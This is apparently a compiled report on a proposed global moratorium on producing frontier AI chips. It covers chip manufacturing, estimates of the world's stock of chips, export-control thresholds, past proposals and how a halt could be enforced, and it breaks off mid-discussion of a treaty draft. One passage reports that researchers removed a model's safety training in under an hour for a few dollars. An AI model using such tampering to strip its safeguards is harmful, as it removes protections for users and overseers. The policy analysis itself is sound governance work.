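# A global moratorium on producing frontier AI chips: how it would work, how it could be verified and whether it is feasible

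## AI chips, how they are made, and where the idea of a halt came from

A global moratorium on producing frontier AI chips is a proposed agreement among governments to stop the manufacture of the processors that AI companies need for their most capable systems. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and is usually installed in a data centre with thousands of others. A frontier AI chip is one that performs above a threshold set in the agreement. The moratorium, or production halt, would apply only to making new chips, so companies could keep and use the chips they already have unless a separate rule forbade it.

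Supporters of a moratorium fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and they want to slow or stop that work. They focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, while computing hardware is a physical good from an extremely concentrated supply chain. A government can detect a large cluster of chips, count the chips and block access to them. The paper surveys many policies that could build on these facts without prescribing any of them.

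### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them with an input. To process text, a computer performs a long series of multiplications and additions using the weights. Within each layer of the network, most of these operations are independent of one another, so a chip that does many thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts the advantage over consumer processors at tens to thousands of times. Its example is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that costs around $30,000 and needs the power supply and cooling of a data centre.

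Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in each prediction and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A common rule of thumb for the total number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per weight on the way through the network, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the adjustments costs about four more.

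By the formula, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text, about the scale of the largest openly released models of 2024, takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, but engineers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need more than 2,800 years. A group of 16,000 chips would need about two months, provided that the network joining them is fast enough for them to work as a single machine. Developers have since gone well beyond this scale because, as Sastry and colleagues note, general performance improves predictably as more computing power goes into training. By August 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It, a cutting-edge training run used more than 100,000 chips.

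Inference is the running of a finished model. The weights stay fixed, and each token takes only the two operations per weight, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a couple of seconds on one H100 at the same efficiency. That is a tiny fraction of the training run, but a service that gave a billion such answers a day would use as many operations as the whole training run in about six weeks. This is why companies that have finished training a model still want more chips. Research also uses computing power. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said that running more experiments, like larger models and wider deployment, depends on vast quantities of it.

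### From design to data centre

Making an H100 starts with engineers at Nvidia, who use specialised software to lay out some 80 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that do the chip's arithmetic. Chip design took a lot of labour even when chips were far simpler. Intel's Pentium 4, with 42 million transistors, occupied hundreds of engineers for five years, according to a 2005 analysis by Brown and Linden quoted in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*. Nvidia has no chip factory of its own, so like most designers of AI chips it sends the finished design to a contract manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC. The other main families of AI chip come from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that these chips and Nvidia's together provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

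AI chips are made from wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Building the Pause Button*, names Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic as suppliers. A fab is a factory that turns blank wafers into chips. Its output is usually measured in wafer starts, with one start counted each time a blank wafer enters the production line. One wafer has room for about sixty chips the size of an H100, some of which will be defective.

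Inside the fab, machines build up the circuit layer by layer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, wash away part of the film and then etch or deposit material on the bare areas. They repeat this cycle dozens of times, and a wafer typically spends months in production. The projection step is called lithography, and light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which are each the size of a school bus and weigh about 200 tons. Manufacturers sort their technology into generations, or process nodes, with names such as "5-nanometre". These names once described a real dimension on the chip but are now little more than labels.

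A processor this fast would spend much of its time idle if it had to wait for weights to arrive from ordinary memory. The 400-billion-weight model above takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and all of it must pass through the arithmetic units repeatedly. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected by vertical wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, in factories separate from those that make the processors. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the example model's weights alone would fill the memory of ten H100s.

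Advanced packaging combines the processor and memory in one module. A packaging plant mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with wiring much finer than a circuit board's, then seals them together. This is a specialised process, and a shortage of packaging capacity has at times limited how many AI chips the industry could deliver. Brown and Linden's 2005 finding that assembly needed cheaper facilities and less skill than fabrication therefore no longer describes AI chips well.

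Other firms then build the modules into servers. An H100 server commonly holds eight. A data-centre operator installs the servers in racks with cooling and fast network links. One chip draws about as much power as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much as a small city. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get from delivery to paid use. It had cut this to weeks by late that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

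### Stock and flow

The chips that already exist are the stock, and those that factories add each year are the flow. If a year starts with a stock of S, factories produce F chips, and R chips fail or are retired, the next year starts with S + F − R. A production halt sets F to zero but leaves the existing chips in place, so the stock shrinks only as chips fail or owners retire them.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts each type by comparing its maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, with the H100's. The conversion is rough because a chip with a high maximum speed may have too little memory or too slow a network link for some tasks.

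Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if it takes two. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that a slightly earlier count of just over 15 million corresponded to more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

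Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were produced that year. A halt at the start of 2025 would have frozen the stock near 7 million, compared with 20 million a year later. For 2026, Feith's testimony cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American production would reach about 6.89 million B300-equivalents. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip with somewhat more than twice the H100's 8-bit speed, so this is roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole world had running at the start of the year. Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold during 2026, which implies even higher production.

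Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their chips from such companies. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by then, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. The five developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half of the world's total at that point. A developer can therefore expand for a time by renting a larger share of existing chips, even if the total stops growing.

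### Where the idea of a halt came from

The idea of halting chip production predates the AI boom. *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008), which the software engineer Anthony Berglas kept revising until 2012, called for a moratorium on producing faster computers. Berglas expected that a machine about as good at programming as a person would rewrite itself into something far more intelligent, and that natural selection among such machines would favour those that displaced humanity. He saw no way to outlaw the software, since a small team anywhere might write it, but he thought a ban on making chips could work because nobody can make them in a garage. Such a ban would "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". His precedent was the control of nuclear fuel. Anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can make a crude bomb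 relatively easily, and the world has kept the bomb from spreading further by controlling these materials.

Berglas recognised that his plan might fail because existing computers, joined together in large numbers, might already be able to rival a human brain. Desktop computers of the time could understand speech almost as well as people, a task he thought used at least 0.01 per cent of the brain. On that crude comparison, a machine ten thousand times as fast as a desktop would probably rival a whole brain, and he thought engineers could build one from specialised hardware in the very near future. He concluded that governments should ideally destroy existing processors as well and go back to machines about as powerful as those of 1990, which he thought sufficient for nearly every useful purpose except video games with elaborate graphics. Even then, he hoped only to delay AI by a few decades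 or perhaps centuries. He seems to have given up on the idea later. In a note, *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Sotala and Yampolskiy, who reported that Berglas had told them he no longer thought it possible to restrict hardware effectively or to prevent the creation of human-level AI.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay begun in 2012, the independent writer Gwern Branwen examined whether anyone could slow Moore's law, the long-running trend towards ever more transistors on a chip. Branwen argued that the pace of hardware progress affects which software people can create, that chip manufacture is physically very centralised, and that the factories are vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists. Branwen concluded that whoever can act on the factories can steer Moore's law, and supported the argument with evidence on the factories' cost and fragility. The concern at the time was mainly the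 simulation of whole human brains, which would need enormous computing power. Branwen expressly declined to argue that a slowdown would be a good thing.

Both writers focused on the speed of future chips. As AI companies began to connect thousands of chips, the number of chips and the few firms that supply them came to matter as much as the speed of each chip. In 2022 the newsletter Slow Boring suggested ASML as a possible means of controlling AI research, because every fab for modern chips depends on its machines.

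In October 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause on frontier AI development could significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The pause he described included a moratorium on developing and producing some types of computing hardware. If only Western countries paused large training runs and chip production continued, he expected "more ambiguous impacts on global catastrophic risk", because developers could use the extra hardware to catch up faster afterwards and some work would move to laxer countries. He thought a global pause of this kind was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and most of the essay defends a milder measure, under which companies commit in advance to stop if their models become dangerous before adequate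 safeguards exist.

Proposals multiplied in 2025 and 2026. The preparatory steps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) begin with locating the world's AI chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now* would end the production and sale of new accelerators for training clusters. David Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* would go further and eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

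### The argument in five premises

Branwen's chain of claims dealt with machines and geography. An agreement between rival governments also depends on inspection and on consent, so the present-day case for a production halt has five premises:

1. New chips matter for AI progress. If the supply stopped, developers would improve their models much more slowly, despite the chips they already have and whatever they can gain from better algorithms.
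2. Few sites can make frontier AI chips, so an agreement needs to bind only a small number of companies and the countries where they operate.
3. Nobody can rebuild this production quickly elsewhere, or hide it. A country that stayed out of the agreement, or broke it in secret, would need years to produce such chips in quantity.
4. Outsiders can check a halt. In particular, inspectors can tell whether a fab that still makes chips for phones and cars is also making frontier AI chips.
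5. The governments whose agreement is necessary could accept the cost, and could go on accepting it for as long as the halt lasts.

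## What would be banned and what would not

A production halt would require each participating government to prevent anyone on its territory from making AI chips above an agreed performance threshold, regardless of who ordered them or why. Chips below the threshold would stay legal to make, and owners of existing chips could still use them, sell them or rent them out.

The agreement would also have to define when a chip counts as made. If it banned only finished modules, companies could stockpile processors and memory and assemble them as soon as the moratorium ended or collapsed. A workable definition has to cover fabricating the processor as well as packaging, and probably making the memory too.

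### How a halt differs from nearby policies

Governments already restrict AI chips through export controls, which limit who may buy the chips but not how many factories may make. When the United States refuses Nvidia a licence to supply a Chinese company, TSMC can still make the chip and Nvidia can sell it to someone else. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 follows this pattern. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires them for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super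 Intelligence Technology* (2026), closes the remote-access loophole while committing the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

A cap on training runs limits what owners do with their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the 400-billion-weight model used as an example earlier takes 36 times as many. With only a cap, fabs could keep producing chips and owners could use every new one for inference. If production were halted without a cap, a developer could still train the largest model possible on its existing chips.

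The US senator Bernie Sanders, who is worried about much more than loss of control, has called for a moratorium on building data centres. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he writes that AI could displace tens of millions of workers and that 72 per cent of American teenagers in one poll had used AI companions. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a looser measure, in which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Either policy would leave chip production legal. Operators could put new chips into existing buildings, and Nvidia's B200 (a 2024 design) does about 60 per cent more arithmetic per watt than the H100, according to the company's specifications. A moratorium in one country would also push some construction abroad.

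Controls built into chips would let production continue but make the chips easier to supervise. PauseAI describes chips that could prove their location, to within tens of kilometres, by answering messages from trusted servers. It also describes firmware that would require a licence for use beyond a set number of cycles, and thinks this is possible within a year. A more speculative design could destroy itself under programmed conditions. Some of these controls need new hardware, so a complete halt would prevent the replacement of today's chips with ones that are easier to monitor, unless the agreement exempted the new chips.

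### The versions on offer

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a 2026 essay by the technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz, proposes the simplest version of a halt. Governments would stop the production and sale of all new accelerators "destined for datacenter training clusters". They would enforce the ban through export controls on EUV machines and agreements covering chip fabrication.

Knaan Harpaz argues for limiting hardware because of openly released models. These trail the best private models by three to fifteen months, depending on the measure, and anyone can alter them. Researchers removed the safety training from one such model, Llama 3 70B, in under an hour on a single processor, for less than $2.50. Harpaz argues that caution by the leading companies can therefore delay the danger by a couple of years at most, whereas a limit on hardware would apply to everyone. But a halt would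 not stop that kind of tampering, which needs only one chip. It would help only by preventing anyone from training a dangerous model, so it would have to begin before such a model exists.

The phrase "destined for" is also hard to apply, because a chip manufacturer cannot know what a buyer will do with an accelerator. The same product can train a model, answer users' questions or forecast the weather, so in practice the ban would cover all new data-centre accelerators. Knaan Harpaz accepts that a halt would disrupt scientific computing, medical imaging and financial modelling as well as AI, and would cost trillions of dollars, but argues that existing machines would go on doing today's work.

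The paper also acknowledges that China might refuse, that better algorithms might make large clusters unnecessary, and that the existing stock of chips might be enough for a dangerous training run. Its conditions for resuming production are tentative: a structural understanding of how models work, released weights that resist tampering, and enforceable international agreements.

David Krueger, an assistant professor of AI at the University of Montreal, proposes that governments close the factories that make the most advanced chips and get rid of the chips already in data centres. They could buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unrecorded chips, perhaps well above the market price. Some specialists might have to accept surveillance so that they could not restart the work in secret. Krueger regards his plan as a way to avoid much wider surveillance. If the hardware stays and dangerous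 AI becomes cheaper to build, he expects governments either to monitor everyone's computing more and more closely or, after a disaster, to bomb data centres.

In *AI is not inevitable*, an earlier statement of the idea, Krueger compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons and argues that political will could be greater this time because superintelligence does not exist yet. By September 2026 he had gone beyond hardware policy and was calling for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development" (quoted in Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*). He had welcomed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the industry down, but thought it was too weak.

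Krueger's outline leaves the boundary of the ban vague. He expects consumers to lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. Yet TSMC's most advanced factories also make phone and laptop processors. Governments could keep those production lines open under inspection, or close them and have consumer electronics use chips made with an older process.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather monitor chip production than stop it. *An International Agreement* proposes that inspectors track new chips from fabrication to registered data centres, and that production stop only at factories where they cannot do this, until they can. A country that cooperated fully might therefore never have to stop production. The draft also allows a production cap, set high enough to replace ageing chips and permit modest growth but low enough to prevent stockpiling.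 A complete ban is the fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. The Institute agrees that a world without AI chips would have a longer breakout time, but doubts that this is worth losing the services the chips provide.

A freeze on process nodes or chip speeds would stop chips from getting better without limiting how many are made. There is little evidence that anyone prominent has proposed this as an AI safety measure. According to *A Radical Proposal* (2026), a news item on the website Creati.ai, a *USA Today* op-ed in January 2026 called for a treaty to halt the development of nodes beyond about 2 or 1.4 nanometres. The op-ed was probably Krueger's. AllMind AI's summary of his opinion piece *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can* lists his demands as an end to the production of advanced AI chips, restrictions on data centres and international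 negotiations during 2026. The list does not include a freeze on future nodes, which would be far milder than what Krueger asks for elsewhere, so this report does not rely on Creati.ai's account of that point.

Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, makes a fuller case for a speed limit, but on other grounds. Burns wants to replace the race to fit more transistors into each chip with "computational sufficiency", meaning enough computing power for society's needs and no more. Burns hopes this would reduce energy use, lower costs and make room for new manufacturers, and does not argue from the danger of superintelligence.

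A node freeze would be a weak way to slow AI. TSMC makes both the H100 and the B200 on variants of its 5-nanometre technology, yet the B200 has more than twice the arithmetic speed because Nvidia changed the design and put two large processors in one package. A freeze would also not limit the number of chips made. If factories repeated their 2025 output of about 13 million H100-equivalents each year, the stock would grow from 20 million to 46 million in two years, before subtracting retired chips. The Institute's draft deals with quality separately, by restricting research on better AI chips and better ways of making them.

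### Putting a number on the line

A manufacturer needs to know whether a chip is legal before the first wafer enters the production line. US export rules have a measure that could serve, called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts each step as two operations, hence the factor of 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip often runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300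 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Manufacturers are not allowed to use the inflated speeds they advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors used from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onward.

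The thresholds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The stricter of two categories covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The milder category covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Both categories exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The rules of January and November 2026 still refer to this classification.

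The table applies the formula to a data-centre chip, a gaming card and a phone processor. The speeds are those published by Nvidia and Apple, and the areas are approximate.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Controlled, but eligible for an exception |
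| Apple A17 Pro | 35, presumably at 8 bits | 280 | 104 | 2.7 | Not controlled |

The phone figure covers only the part of the chip that Apple built for neural networks. The graphics unit might add 70 or so, which still leaves the H100 more than 40 times ahead. Any plausible threshold would therefore separate phones from data-centre accelerators, but the gaming card is much closer to the boundary.

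Governments could keep the TPP formula but set a different threshold for a halt, as the United States has done in its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its licensing policy for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, naming Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. If a halt used a TPP threshold of 21,000, production of the H100 could continue without limit.

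### Hard cases

TSMC makes the A17 Pro phone processor on a 3-nanometre process, a newer generation than the H100's, so a ban on advanced nodes would affect the phone chip before the AI chip. *An International Agreement* suggests two other marks of an AI chip: a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). The memory is the better clue because phone processors now contain matrix circuits too, but not every AI chip uses HBM. Groq designed one that uses fast memory on the processor itself instead, and designed it for a 14-nanometre process, which needs no EUV machine. The chip's published speed of 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits gives it a TPP of 6,000, so a TPP threshold of 4,800 would cover it even though a rule based on HBM or EUV would not.

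US rules also include a test for factories that do not know what a chip does. Fabs and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption can be overturned by an approved designer's data sheet or by a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package, with a higher limit in later years for chips without HBM. The fab can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. The test easily separates the A17 Pro, which has about 19 billion transistors, from the H100, which has about 80 billion, but it does not separate the H100 from Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion. A transistor count is therefore useful for deciding which chips to examine, but it would be a poor definition of what to ban.

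*If Anyone Builds It* expects controls on AI chips to have minimal impact on consumer hardware. This is true for games consoles and modest graphics cards, but the RTX 4090 gaming card exceeds the threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP). Three of these cards have the same TPP as one H100. They are a poor substitute for it because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the H100's fast links to other chips, though many AI tasks can run within both limits.

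The US has treated gaming cards leniently. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the October 2023 rules exempted some chips for consumer applications and required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just under the threshold. Nvidia then produced a version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090D, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. This small change satisfies the law but makes almost no difference to what the card can do. A halt with the same threshold would encourage chipmakers to make similar changes. Gaming cards also get faster with each generation, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover more of the ordinary models.

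If a halt covered only processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could go on producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the stockpile would shorten the time a country needed to resume making AI chips. HBM sold alone has no total processing performance (TPP) because it does no arithmetic, so US rules set a separate threshold for it of 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package. A stack of HBM3, the type introduced with the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which puts it above 7 on this measure. The memory on gaming cards is below 1. This threshold is one of the clearer ones available, and a halt could use it with little harm to other electronics. Once a packaging plant has joined the memory to a processor, the rules apply to the whole module based on its TPP instead.

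A designer might try to escape a TPP limit by splitting one large processor into several smaller ones. This fails if the pieces share a package, because the rule adds up the TPP of every processing unit in it. If they are sold separately, the performance density test can still apply. A quarter of an H100 has a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, but its density is still 19.4, so it fails the density test. A tenth of an H100 has a TPP of 1,582, just under the 1,600 floor for the density test, so neither test restricts it. Splitting chips this finely would be legal but expensive, because a buyer would need ten of them for every H100, with far more wiring and packaging, and would lose some performance moving data between them.

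The US added the density test after Nvidia found an easy way around the first rule, issued in October 2022. That rule applied only to chips that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, kept most of the arithmetic speed, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones.

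No limit on individual chips can prevent someone from connecting thousands of permitted ones. The Institute therefore limits the total hardware in one place or network instead of drawing a sharp line between AI chips and other chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, would have to be in a monitored facility. Measured by TPP, 48 RTX 4090s would exceed the limit, as would about 900 A17 Pros. Few individuals own that much hardware. A fab could not enforce this rule, because it applies to how many chips an owner connects and the chips themselves are identical. A production halt that exempts any consumer chips would therefore also need a rule on clusters, which would bring back some of the data centre monitoring that the halt was supposed to make unnecessary.

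**Replacements for failed chips.** An agreement that allows replacements should measure them in TPP or H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, because replacing each broken H100 with a B200 would more than double the computing power. Even then, owners could report working chips as broken, collect new ones and keep both. The Institute's draft counts a broken chip as functional until officials certify its destruction. Allowing replacements also keeps part of the industry running, which makes the halt a low production cap in practice. For illustration, if 5 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents failed each year, factories would have to make a million new ones annually, about a thirteenth of their output in 2025.

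### Narrow and broad lines

Nvidia's H20 illustrates what a narrow ban would still allow. Nvidia built it for the Chinese market after the 2023 rules, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both figures are just below the thresholds, so the chip could be exported without a licence until the US government began requiring one in 2025. It takes almost seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads from it faster, which can matter more than raw speed for inference, where processors often wait for data. Under a halt with the same thresholds, TSMC could use all its AI capacity to make chips of this kind. Training would become slower and more expensive, but companies could keep adding hardware to run the models they already have.

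If the thresholds were lowered to close the gap, they would soon cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card that sold for about $600, has a TPP of roughly 1,860 and a density of about 6.3. It would fall into the stricter US category without the exemption for chips not intended for data centres. With the exemption, a manufacturer can sell powerful chips as gaming products to buyers who build clusters from them. Negotiators would have to restrict some ordinary products, accept this loophole or police the buyers.

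A broader ban would affect many more kinds of chips. The Institute's draft defines an "advanced computer chip" as one made at 28 nanometres or below, but uses that category only to control trade with countries outside the agreement. A production ban at that threshold would cover nearly every modern phone and laptop processor and many of the chips in cars and network equipment. Krueger's list of vulnerable points in the supply chain even includes the quartz mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Wafer makers melt silicon for all kinds of chips in crucibles made with this very pure quartz, so closing the mines would threaten the supply of simple microcontrollers (the small chips inside washing machines and medical devices) as well as AI accelerators.

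The most defensible limits are probably close to the existing American ones: a TPP of 4,800 for every chip, the density test for data-centre products, and a separate limit on memory. A regulator would need the power to revise them quickly, since Nvidia has repeatedly released products just below a published threshold. The limits would also end production of the fastest gaming cards and of new accelerators for weather forecasting and other science, because the newest scientific machines use the same chips as AI.

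## How production would be stopped and restarted

Once governments had agreed on thresholds, each would have to order the companies on its territory to comply. Taiwan would order TSMC to stop making the banned processors. South Korea and the United States would do the same for high-bandwidth memory at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the Netherlands would restrict ASML's sales of machines. China would have to give similar orders to its own chipmakers, and every country with an advanced packaging plant would need to act too.

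Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a "Chip Production Moratorium" in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They see no technological obstacle to shutting down a fab in a way that other countries can confirm. Their two-paragraph outline doesn't give the order of events, but chip companies have stopped and restarted individual products often enough to show roughly how a moratorium would proceed.

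### The order of events

Some host governments already have laws they could use. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. According to Dutch News' *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after “constructive talks”* (2025), a seldom-used law let him overturn company decisions that could move production or expertise abroad. China retaliated by temporarily halting deliveries of chips to European customers, including carmakers, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. TechRepublic's *Netherlands Pauses Move to Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker Nexperia* notes the importance of packaging and finishing plants in China. A government that halted AI chip production on its own could face similar retaliation from any country that controls another stage of production, which is a good reason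 for all host governments to issue their orders on the same day.

Taiwan poses a particular problem because China would not accept it as a fellow signatory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

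**Designs and wafer starts.** The orders would take effect first at the beginning of production. Fabs would start no more wafers for banned chips, and designers would send the fabs no new designs. Each chip needs its own set of photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, so officials could seal the masks for a banned chip and leave the line free to make others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", lists the masks for EUV machines among the items that an international body would track.

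A halt ordered at the 2025 production rate of 13 million H100-equivalents a year would leave 5 to 6.5 million of them unfinished, or a quarter to a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This assumes an AI chip takes 20 to 26 weeks to make. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, says turning a blank wafer into a finished one takes 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. Packaging and testing add about six weeks.

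Governments could let the factories finish these chips, store them or destroy them. Finishing them would add several months of production to the stock after the halt began. Partly processed wafers are hard to store because some steps have to follow one another within hours, before the exposed surfaces oxidise. Finished wafers keep for years in dry nitrogen, but they would be the easiest thing to use in a breakout, since a packaging plant could turn them into working modules in weeks. Destruction avoids this problem but would probably require compensation. Neither the Institute's draft nor the Pause Button paper has a rule for unfinished wafers, which is a serious gap given how many there would be.

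Advance warning would make the problem worse, because at the 2025 rate factories would add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents each month between the announcement and the start of the halt, and more if they sped up production. The Institute's draft gives countries 120 days to move existing chips into declared facilities but has no separate timetable for production.

**Memory and packaging.** An order to stop can reach the later stages of production within days. In August 2025, after Beijing had urged Chinese companies not to use Nvidia's H20, Nvidia reportedly told Samsung to stop work on the chip's memory and Amkor to stop packaging it (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Reportedly Asks Samsung, Amkor, and Foxconn to Pause H20 Production*, 2025). It also asked Foxconn to suspend its part of the finishing work, according to two people briefed on the matter (Business Recorder, *Nvidia asks Foxconn to suspend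 work for H20 chip, sources say*, 2025). These suppliers were following their customer's instructions, and they might resist a government that wanted them to turn away a customer still willing to pay.

**Lithography machines.** Deloitte notes that the United States already influences who can buy EUV machines by coordinating export restrictions with the Netherlands. A halt would extend the restrictions to all buyers. CTech (2026) reported that in October 2026 ASML expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 and was discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. If those deliveries went ahead, the industry would have far more capacity at the end of the halt than at the start.

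Servicing is harder to restrict. EUV machines need regular parts and maintenance from ASML, so withdrawing service would gradually disable them, including those that print phone processors. Governments could license servicing plant by plant and refuse it where operators turned inspectors away. The Institute's draft regulates the sale and transfer of equipment but does not mention maintenance.

**Lines that also make other chips.** Barnett and colleagues suggest inspecting fabs that go on making phone and laptop processors to confirm that they produce only authorised designs. Such a fab would in effect need a list of permitted chips and a record of every wafer start. TSMC can move capacity between products quickly. When the US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia gave up the capacity it had booked and TSMC switched the lines to other customers' chips, according to a report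 carried by Dunya News. In a general halt, though, some lines would stand idle because there would not be enough other work. TSMC earned more than half of its 2025 revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, and phone makers could not suddenly buy that much more.

### Tracking, caps and quotas in the drafts

Article VI of the Institute's draft is the most detailed treaty text on the subject. It would stop production only where inspectors cannot track it. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would follow AI chips through every stage, from making the processor and the memory through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to installation in a declared data centre. If a plant closed or switched to other products under the agency's oversight, monitoring there would end.

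Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, thinks this is feasible because so few factories are involved. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he estimates that about three factories make nearly all the processors, a figure he calls speculative, and argues that inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

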